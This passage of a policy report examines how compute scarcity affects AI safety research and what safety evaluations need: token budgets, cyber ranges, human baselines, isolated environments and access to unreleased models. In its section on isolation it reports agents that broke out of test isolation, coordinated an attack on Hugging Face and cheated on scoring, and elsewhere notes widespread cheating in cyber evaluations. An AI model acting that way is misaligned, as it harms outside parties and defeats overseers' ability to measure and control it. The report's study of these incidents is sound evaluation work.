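The risk at full speed rises in the second and third rows because the baseline already assumes that safety research lowers it. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in any plan to slow AI development.

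The threshold for who should pay is just as sensitive:

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116% |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |

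Gan finds that the threshold exceeds 95% once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute. At that point, taking compute for safety work from capability research gives up less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the compute for extra safety work there should come from capability research.

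The figures are too close to settle the matter. The 73% includes compute for free Claude users. Reducing the Tom's Hardware estimate of 66% by 6% for safety gives about 62%, just under the threshold, but the 66% was a minimum. The model also leaves out rivals' reactions, the developer's profits and any effect on how much compute the developer buys.

### Does scarcity take compute away from safety?

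The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Customers, capability research and safety research use the same chips, and few chips are idle.
2. When chips are short, developers put customers before research.
3. Within research, they put capability before safety.
4. Safety researchers learn less when they have less compute.

There is good evidence that chips are shared across uses. In its prospectus, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has exceeded capacity.

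However, developers don't always put customers first. Serving paying customers took up at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, when the company was turning business away. Research's share therefore seems to have grown during the shortage. At OpenAI, by contrast, research and development fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Gan cites.

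Safety's small share of research compute is consistent with developers favouring capability, but it doesn't prove that safety teams wanted more chips and couldn't get them. The reported refusals at OpenAI are better evidence, though they concern one team more than two years ago. Figures for safety's share before and after a shortage would help, but no developer has published them. Developers also have a commercial reason to give chips to some safety work. Anthropic says it has delayed releases until its safety measures caught up, and a developer can make money by finishing a test that is holding up a release. Developers have no such incentive to give chips to alignment research that might produce results in three years.

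With less compute, safety researchers would almost certainly run fewer experiments, but their learning might slow only modestly. In Gan's formula, halving the compute for safety research slows learning by only 15%. But work that needs an entire frontier model in memory may be impossible with half the chips it requires.

### Does scarcity buy time?

Scarcity could still help safety if it slows capability research more than safety research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 improvements in training methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically.

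This counts all improvements equally, though a few may account for most of the progress. It also covers only ideas that worked, and researchers may have needed many failed experiments to find them. The compute needed for the more demanding improvements has doubled every year.

Newer evidence also suggests that progress depends on more than the final training run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Finding those algorithms takes compute too, so a shortage can slow progress even if final training runs stay small.

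Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how the two effects compare. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute loses 20, and that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Safety learning follows the formula above, but with the amount of safety compute in place of its share, and compute doesn't grow:

| How the developer shares the loss | Capability / safety / customers | Time to the next model | Safety knowledge gained by then |
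|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 50 / 5 / 45 | As planned | As planned |
| Every use loses 20% | 40 / 4 / 36 | 12% longer | 6% more |
| Customers lose nothing | 32 / 3 / 45 | 25% longer | About 12% more |
| Safety loses most | 42 / 2 / 36 | 9% longer | 11% less |

Safety research benefits from the first two kinds of shortage because the extra time more than makes up for slower learning. If capability research loses 20% of its compute, safety research ends up worse off only if it loses more than about 38%. But this relies on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If all of it needed dedicated compute, safety research would neither gain nor lose when every use lost 20%. A longer wait also means more months in which people can misuse the current model or the model can act against its developer's intentions.

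### When everyone is short and when only some are

A shortage of memory chips affects every developer, so it is more likely to allow extra time for safety work than a shortage that affects only one. No developer can gain a lead just because a rival has run short, so developers are under less pressure to cut safety work to catch up.

Frontier developers can protect themselves from a shortage by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the biggest frontier developers combined probably used less than half. If they used half, they could double their compute by taking everyone else's. A worldwide shortage may therefore hurt universities and small companies long before it slows frontier developers.

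A shortage at one developer delays the frontier less than a shortage that affects every developer. If the leader is four months ahead and a cancelled contract delays it by nine months, a rival can release an equally strong model after four. If the developer that loses its chips isn't the leader, the frontier may not slow at all.

Such a shortage also changes who does the research. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of compute, and A uses 10% of its compute for safety while B uses 4%, for a total of 14 units. If a supplier moves 50 units from A to B, the total falls to 11, and if it moves 50 from B to A instead, the total rises to 17, although neither developer has changed the share it uses for safety.

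Rivals may depend on the leader's progress, however. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too. If a shortage hit only American companies, Chinese developers could therefore take longer to catch up than the current gap suggests.

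American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies slow companies behind the frontier, so the frontier itself moves about as fast as before. With the limits in place, American developers could delay longer for safety work without losing their lead, though they might not use the time that way.

A deliberate slowdown could avoid some of these problems by setting a minimum share of compute for safety research, which a chip shortage does not do. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, governments should encourage developers to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses, without putting cautious developers at a disadvantage. As one example, the AI Futures Project has proposed reserving at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave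 at most 5% for capability research.

### Compute for researchers outside the companies

Researchers at universities and non-profits need either credits to query a developer's models or accelerators on which to run models with public weights. Governments and AI companies provide some of both. These were the main programmes and their terms in 2025:

| Programme | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
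| UK AI Research Resource | Free time on supercomputers, including Isambard-AI with 5,448 Nvidia chips | British researchers and some companies, by application |
| Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | Grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits across all projects | Alignment researchers, including those abroad |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Time on government computers, and cloud and model credits donated by companies | Researchers and teachers in the United States |
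| EU AI Factories | Up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast-track scheme | Mainly start-ups and small companies, with separate calls for scientists |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of credits for using its models | Researchers whose proposals OpenAI accepts |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $15,000 of compute a month per fellow | People chosen to work full-time with Anthropic mentors for several months |

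These amounts are enough for useful work on small models. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per accelerator, $15,000 a month keeps about seven running continuously. The EU's 50,000 chip-hours would run an eight-chip server for more than eight months, but they are less than 2% of what DeepSeek needed for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024.

Most public programmes serve all of science, so safety researchers compete with people who study proteins or the weather. Renting as many chips as Isambard-AI has for six months would cost about $72 million at the same $3 per chip per hour. That is a fifth of the $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026, and safety research gets only part of Isambard-AI's time.

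The Alignment Project is smaller but reserved for safety research. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, partly through a contribution from OpenAI. Because the British institute runs the selection, researchers can use the money for work that might embarrass OpenAI without asking the company for credits. Credits directly from a developer are quicker to use, but the developer decides who gets them and can stop giving them.

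Scarcity affects cash grants and allocations of computing time differently. If the price of renting accelerators rises by half, a cash grant buys a third fewer hours. An allocation on a public supercomputer keeps its value, though more researchers will apply for one. Governments that want to protect outside safety research from a chip shortage could therefore reserve a fixed number of hours for it on machines they already own.

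## The compute, facilities and people that safety testing needs

Besides compute, evaluators need isolated environments, specialist facilities and skilled people. Some of these inputs take longer to get than compute, and a handful of organisations hold most of them:

| Input | Who has it | Known cost | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI agents | Developers, and evaluators with credits or grants | About $50 to $10,000 a run | None, if the money is there |
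| Isolated environments | Developers, government institutes, a few contractors | Not published | About two months to repair after one failure |
| Simulated networks | UK AI Security Institute, a few security companies | Not published | Five months for the hardest |
| Laboratories and volunteers | Universities, specialist research groups, national laboratories | Not published | Eight weeks for one trial, plus months of preparation and analysis |
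| Cleared staff and premises | Governments and their contractors | Not published | Often more than six months for one clearance |
| Human baselines | METR and a few others, using paid experts | Over $1 million for 50 long tasks | Thousands of expert hours |

### Compute caps and measured capability

AI agents read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and the number they use largely determines what a test costs. Evaluators therefore usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how the performance of frontier models changed as this cap rose. The study used seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

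| What AISI measured | Lower cap (tokens) | Higher cap (tokens) | Effect of the higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million | 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Cyber time horizon, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Cyber time horizon, best models | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |

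A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes 80% of the time. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written.

A token cap affects long tasks most. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. One of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At this rate, an agent capped at 2.5 million tokens would run out after the equivalent of 1 hour 40 minutes of human work, which is close to the two-hour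 horizon AISI measured under that cap. That measurement may therefore reflect the cap more than the models' ability.

AISI also gives a much steeper rule of thumb, in which work that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour's work needs millions and a week's needs billions. This doesn't fit AISI's own curve, in which 60 times as much human time needs at most about 60 times as many tokens. The curve is the safer guide, though individual tasks vary a lot around it.

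Token caps also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's estimate of the past year's trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the lower cap, they would double about every 2.9 months under the higher one.

The 14-hour horizon is uncertain because it is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite, which takes a person 12 hours. Without a cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

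### What a small budget misses

If a model succeeds at a task on a small budget, the evaluator knows it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the budget was too small. Someone who wants to misuse the model, or a company that uses it every day, may spend far more than the evaluator did.

A single test run is rarely too expensive, but reliable estimates need many tasks and several attempts at each, as AISI and the security company Irregular found in March 2026. In AISI's latest cyber test, described below, a typical run of one model used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, a run capped at 2.5 million tokens would cost up to about $6, and one capped at 50 million would cost up to $115. Running 78 tasks ten times each would cost up to $4,500 under the lower cap and $90,000 under the higher one.

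OpenAI could easily afford that $90,000. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the higher rate, $90,000 would last about four days, but it would cover six months of compute for an Anthropic research fellow, who gets $15,000 a month.

Repeated runs matter because a rare success can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who can run only ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one.

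Tests of how well AI agents do AI research cost more per run because the agents have to train models themselves. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

AISI is trying to do more testing with a limited budget. Its free optstop tool ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and its researchers are working on ways to predict the results of large test runs from small ones. Until those predictions are reliable, evaluators should at least publish the cap with the score and show whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

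### Cyber ranges and how fast they wear out

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers, services and weak points that experts build for practice attacks. Simpler hacking tests set one puzzle at a time. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, these puzzles are less realistic and complex than a real network and rarely include the monitoring that defenders use.

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026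 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two models did so the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, and the news reports give these results:

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
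| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. But the range had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Nobody can tell from these runs how long the range would have resisted attack without the error. AISI still treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or human help could make them more effective.

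The Last Ones also stayed unsolved only briefly. No model could finish the range when AISI published its first results from it in March 2026, but in April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and also solved AISI's simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

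A simple formula shows how hard a new range has to be. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every d months, and a new test is D times as long as they can handle when work on it begins, models will solve it after about

d × log₂(D) months.

METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, doubles every 3.6 months. If hacking ability improves at the same rate, a cyber range that takes five months to build must be at least 2.6 times as long as today's models can manage to be unsolved when it opens. To stay unsolved for another year, it must be about 26 times as long.

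Evaluators can still use a cyber range after the best models have solved it. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Evaluators could therefore use Zero Energy to see when open models catch up in 2027. AISI could also add live defenders and fix the setup error. The results already show how quickly attacks are getting cheaper, since an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than half as much as one by GPT-6 Astra.

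Other evaluators still have tests that the newest models can't pass. Irregular, for example, tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. Using real products may make the tests easier to renew, because there is always new software to test. However, any flaw a model finds is real, so the evaluator has to keep it secret until the maker has fixed it.

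Companies can also buy ranges. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, and Hack The Box started selling a range for AI agents in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Buying a range saves months of building, but several buyers may get the same scenarios, and widely shared scenarios are more likely to end up in a model's training data.

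### The people who set the human standard

To show that a model can do a ten-hour task, evaluators have to find out how long the task takes a person. METR usually measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) based the first of these estimates on human baselines, which are the times human experts took to do the same tasks.

Many of the tasks are now too easy for the models. Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

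When a model solves nearly everything in a suite, its score depends on the few tasks it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range of plausible time horizons for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. A government could reasonably respond very differently to an AI that can work alone for an afternoon than to one that can do more than a week's work.

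Longer tasks would narrow the range, but they make human baselines expensive. *GPQA*, a well-known set of hard science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, a sum that shocked many academics in 2024. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. Those 3,200 hours would cost only $480,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its study of training speed, so the higher figure implies more expensive specialists or much wasted work.

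If models' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the expert hours needed for the same number of suitably long tasks will grow about tenfold each year. Eventually the experts will also be too slow to keep up. A task of about 620 hours takes one person 3.6 months at 40 hours a week, and by then the models' horizon will have doubled again. On the current trend, models would reach tasks of that length in early 2028.

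Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's existing human baselines rely on a very small and biased sample of its peers. The people METR timed have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also notes that they start with little knowledge of the project, so a regular employee might be much faster. This criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, but it matters less for comparisons between models, because every model is measured against the same tasks and human times.

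Evaluators can estimate how long some work takes people instead of timing it. For its training-speed study, METR interviewed two experienced contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the human effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. Estimates cost very little, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since people and models could both underestimate the time spent on failed attempts.

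Evaluators also need their own staff to design tests and interpret the results. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 people. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That study occupied more than a tenth of METR's staff for most of a quarter.

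Developers are expanding their own safety teams too. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires. This is good for safety research, but it probably makes it harder for outside evaluators to hire.

### Isolation after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents shared an internal software service that didn't keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

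Mistakes in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. Isolation therefore depends partly on careful test design.

Isolation also gets harder as tests get bigger. Suppose each agent runs in its own environment, and each environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious leak. An evaluator who runs 100 agents has a 1% chance of at least one leak, but one who runs 20,000 has an 86% chance. A flaw in a shared service is worse because it can affect every environment at once.

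AISI also had a failure that month. It had given agents the internet access a real attacker would have, and in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge the agents took harmful action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was able to resume most testing around 1 October. During those two months AISI had chips, staff and models, but it couldn't use them for its most dangerous tests without safe environments. At METR's estimated rate of progress, models' time horizons grow by almost half in two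 months.

Stricter isolation can also make a test less realistic. A model without internet access can't look up documentation or download ordinary tools, so the test may understate what an attacker could do with it. Evaluators can copy useful parts of the internet into the closed environment, but that takes more work, and they need to monitor every connection they allow.

Investigating a failure is expensive too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models, or about $22,000 per person per day if all three worked every day. That is nearly as much as the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile uses. They had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable.

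OpenAI published its own findings on the same day in August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Few outside evaluators could have paid for METR's analysis themselves.

Reading agents' records carefully matters even when no agent escapes its test environment. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can pass automatic scoring on a task it didn't really do. AISI has released free software for searching these records, but a person still has to decide whether a suspicious success should count.

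### Laboratories and volunteers

The main question for safety testing in biology is whether AI helps people do dangerous work they couldn't otherwise do. Written tests cost little but measure only knowledge, while a laboratory trial of practical ability needs volunteers, safe materials and supervision.

In one of the largest such studies, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices in summer 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed all the core tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

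The trial gave no sign of a large benefit from AI, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate one. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 640 people, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

Such trials also date quickly. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait for a trial of each one. Between laboratory trials, evaluators have to rely on written tests, expert judgement and computer tasks. They can use an occasional trial to check whether those cheaper methods predict what people can really do.

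Some biological tests don't need a laboratory. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biology software from limited published information. This kind of test requires biologists who can judge the result, but an evaluator can run it on ordinary computers and repeat it with every new model.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

An evaluator has to know the right answer to a question about nuclear weapons to tell whether a model's answer is dangerously correct. The right answer is often secret, so the people who mark the answers need security clearances. In the United States a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, so an evaluator that is short of cleared staff can't hire more before the next model arrives.

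The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has the necessary staff and premises. It began testing an Anthropic model in a top-secret environment in 2024. It later gave Anthropic an unclassified list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build an automatic filter for dangerous conversations.

This uses scarce experts efficiently, because a few security-cleared people can help protect millions of conversations. But outsiders have to take most of the results on trust. They can't see the secret questions or check the marking, and no other American agency has the knowledge to repeat the whole test.

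### How many bodies can test a frontier model

Nobody keeps an official list of capable evaluators. The table counts organisations, other than AI developers, that have a public record of testing frontier models or running studies with them. It is probably incomplete, because private contractors often can't publish their work.

| Risk | Organisations with a public record | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Irregular | 3 |
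| Biology | AISI, CAISI, SecureBio, Deloitte, Active Site | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | 1 |
| Long independent work and AI research | METR, AISI | 2 |
| Deception and sabotage | AISI, Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research | 4 |

Organisations in the same row can't always replace each other. SecureBio is known for difficult written tests in virology and Active Site for laboratory trials, so neither could quickly take over the other's work. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It appears in four of the five rows, so several kinds of testing would suffer at once if it lost its funding or had to stop testing.

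The evaluators also share tools and contractors. AISI's free Inspect software runs tests and records the results, and METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). SpecterOps, which quotes AISI's thanks in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, helped build AISI's cyber ranges and sells ranges to other testers. Irregular has tested OpenAI's models and worked with AISI on testing methods.

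Shared tools make results easier to compare, but they also make evaluators more likely to make the same errors. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they use the same tasks, software and token cap, that chance could be close to 20%.

Their funding is more varied. The British government pays for AISI, and Irregular is a private company. METR gets most of its money from philanthropists, including the Audacious Project. It accepts free computing credits from the big AI companies, but no money. METR might survive losing one donor, but it would struggle to replace $400,000 of credits every time it investigated an incident.

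### Few expert bodies or many

The best argument for having few evaluators is that good tests have high fixed costs. A second range like Zero Energy would take the same small group of specialists another five months. Human baselines for 50 long tasks cost $1 million, which two institutes can split if they share the results instead of each paying in full. AISI and CAISI already pool some of their work, and in July 2026 they jointly tested the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

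Security is another reason to limit the number of evaluators. Each additional one is another place where models may run without their usual safeguards and from which test questions can leak. AISI is a government body with help from Britain's national cyber security agency, but its agents still reached real targets. A university group with two engineers would probably be less able to prevent this.

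If only a few evaluators test a model, they can all miss the same things. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run but none of Irregular's hardest challenges. The tests measure different skills, so a government needs both results to judge the risk. If it saw only the first, it might conclude that hardly any defence could stop the model, and if it saw only the second, it might underestimate the model.

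Having more evaluators would also keep some testing going when one has to stop. During AISI's pause, Irregular could still have tested hacking skills, but there was no obvious replacement for AISI's ranges. Small groups may notice risks that the established ones haven't thought of, and many useful tests of a model's behaviour don't need a range or a laboratory.

Facilities account for most of the high fixed costs, but the benefit of variety comes mainly from having different people design the tests. Governments could therefore pay for a few secure sites, with ranges and enough compute for long runs, and let many outside groups bring their own tasks. They would need at least two sites under separate management, because otherwise one failure like AISI's in July could stop all the groups.

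## How outside testers depend on developers for access

Even an evaluator with skilled staff and a secure site can't test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. How much the evaluator can learn depends on four things:

- Depth: how much of the model they can use, from ordinary queries to the internal weights.
- Information: what the developer tells them about training, safeguards and its own test results.
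- Time: how long they have before the developer releases the model.
- Freedom to publish: what they can report without the developer's approval.

A limit on one aspect of an evaluator's access can cancel the benefit of another. Internal test reports are little use to an evaluator with no time to read them, and an evaluator who finds a serious danger can't warn the public if the developer blocks publication.

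### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal values or train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). With white-box access, they can see and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

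Grey-box access can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, can write out the dangerous answer and add them up:

log P(answer) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + …

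This gives the model's chance of producing the answer in a single pass, though only for that exact wording.

Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels. They match these to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code recognises best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods as ways to meet that standard, but it doesn't define the access each involves.

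| Level | Depth | Information | Time | Matching EU standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, filters switched off, versions that don't refuse, chain of thought | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and responses of the safety filters | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
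| AL3 | Also activations and full access to the safety filters | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for the largest jumps, when the decision to release depends on the results. The match with the code is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

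These labels don't always mean the same thing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses AL1 to AL3 but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore leave out the model's reasoning, which evaluators need to detect cheating. The levels also don't cover freedom to publish, so a developer could grant AL3 access and still stop evaluators from publishing their findings.

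### How long evaluators get

The longest continuous access that OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before it released GPT-5 was more than two weeks and at most three, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has collected figures for individual evaluators from published reports:

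| Model | Access before release | Whose access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 1 week | METR | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Longest for any evaluator | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok-4 (2025) | Over 5 weeks | Longest for any evaluator | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Longest for any evaluator | Future of Life Institute |
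| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 days or less | AISI | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 weeks | METR | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8 days | SecureBio | miclchen |

Twenty business days are four weeks, so testers' access to GPT-5 fell short of even the lowest level. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. Grok-4 is the only model in the table that clearly met the standard, although Charnock and colleagues believed that no frontier company had given evaluators more than 20 business days. The Grok-4 figure comes from xAI's own survey answers, and xAI didn't name the evaluators, so outsiders can't check it.

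Exact lengths of access for models released since July 2026 don't seem to be public. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June but doesn't say how long access lasted. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators said in July that they were getting days instead of weeks. That fits the figure for GPT-5.5, but without figures for each model, it's unclear how widespread the change is.

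Limits on use can further reduce how much testing fits into a short period. Axios reports that evaluators often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can use it. Running 78 tasks ten times each, at 10 million tokens a run, uses 7.8 billion tokens. At an assumed limit of 1 million tokens a minute, this would take about five and a half days. If two other evaluators shared the connection equally, it would take about 16 days, twice as long as SecureBio had.

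Developers also keep changing a model while outsiders test it. AISI couldn't check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and confirmed the fix in its own red-teaming campaigns, but AISI couldn't verify that. Evaluators need several weeks with an early version and a few more days with the final one, because the early version may differ from the one the public gets.

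### Can evaluators afford to criticise developers?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators need the developer's permission again to test its next model, and the developer can usually refuse without giving a reason. Evaluators therefore have a motive to soften their criticism, even if no developer ever punishes them for it.

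Evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a model's public version can be a poor substitute for special access, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters refused some test prompts and sent others to a weaker model. Anthropic also kept users' prompts for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions. Evaluators without special access could measure the effect of the filters but not the model's full abilities.

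Evaluators also depend on developers for information. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously with the treatment of cheating:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

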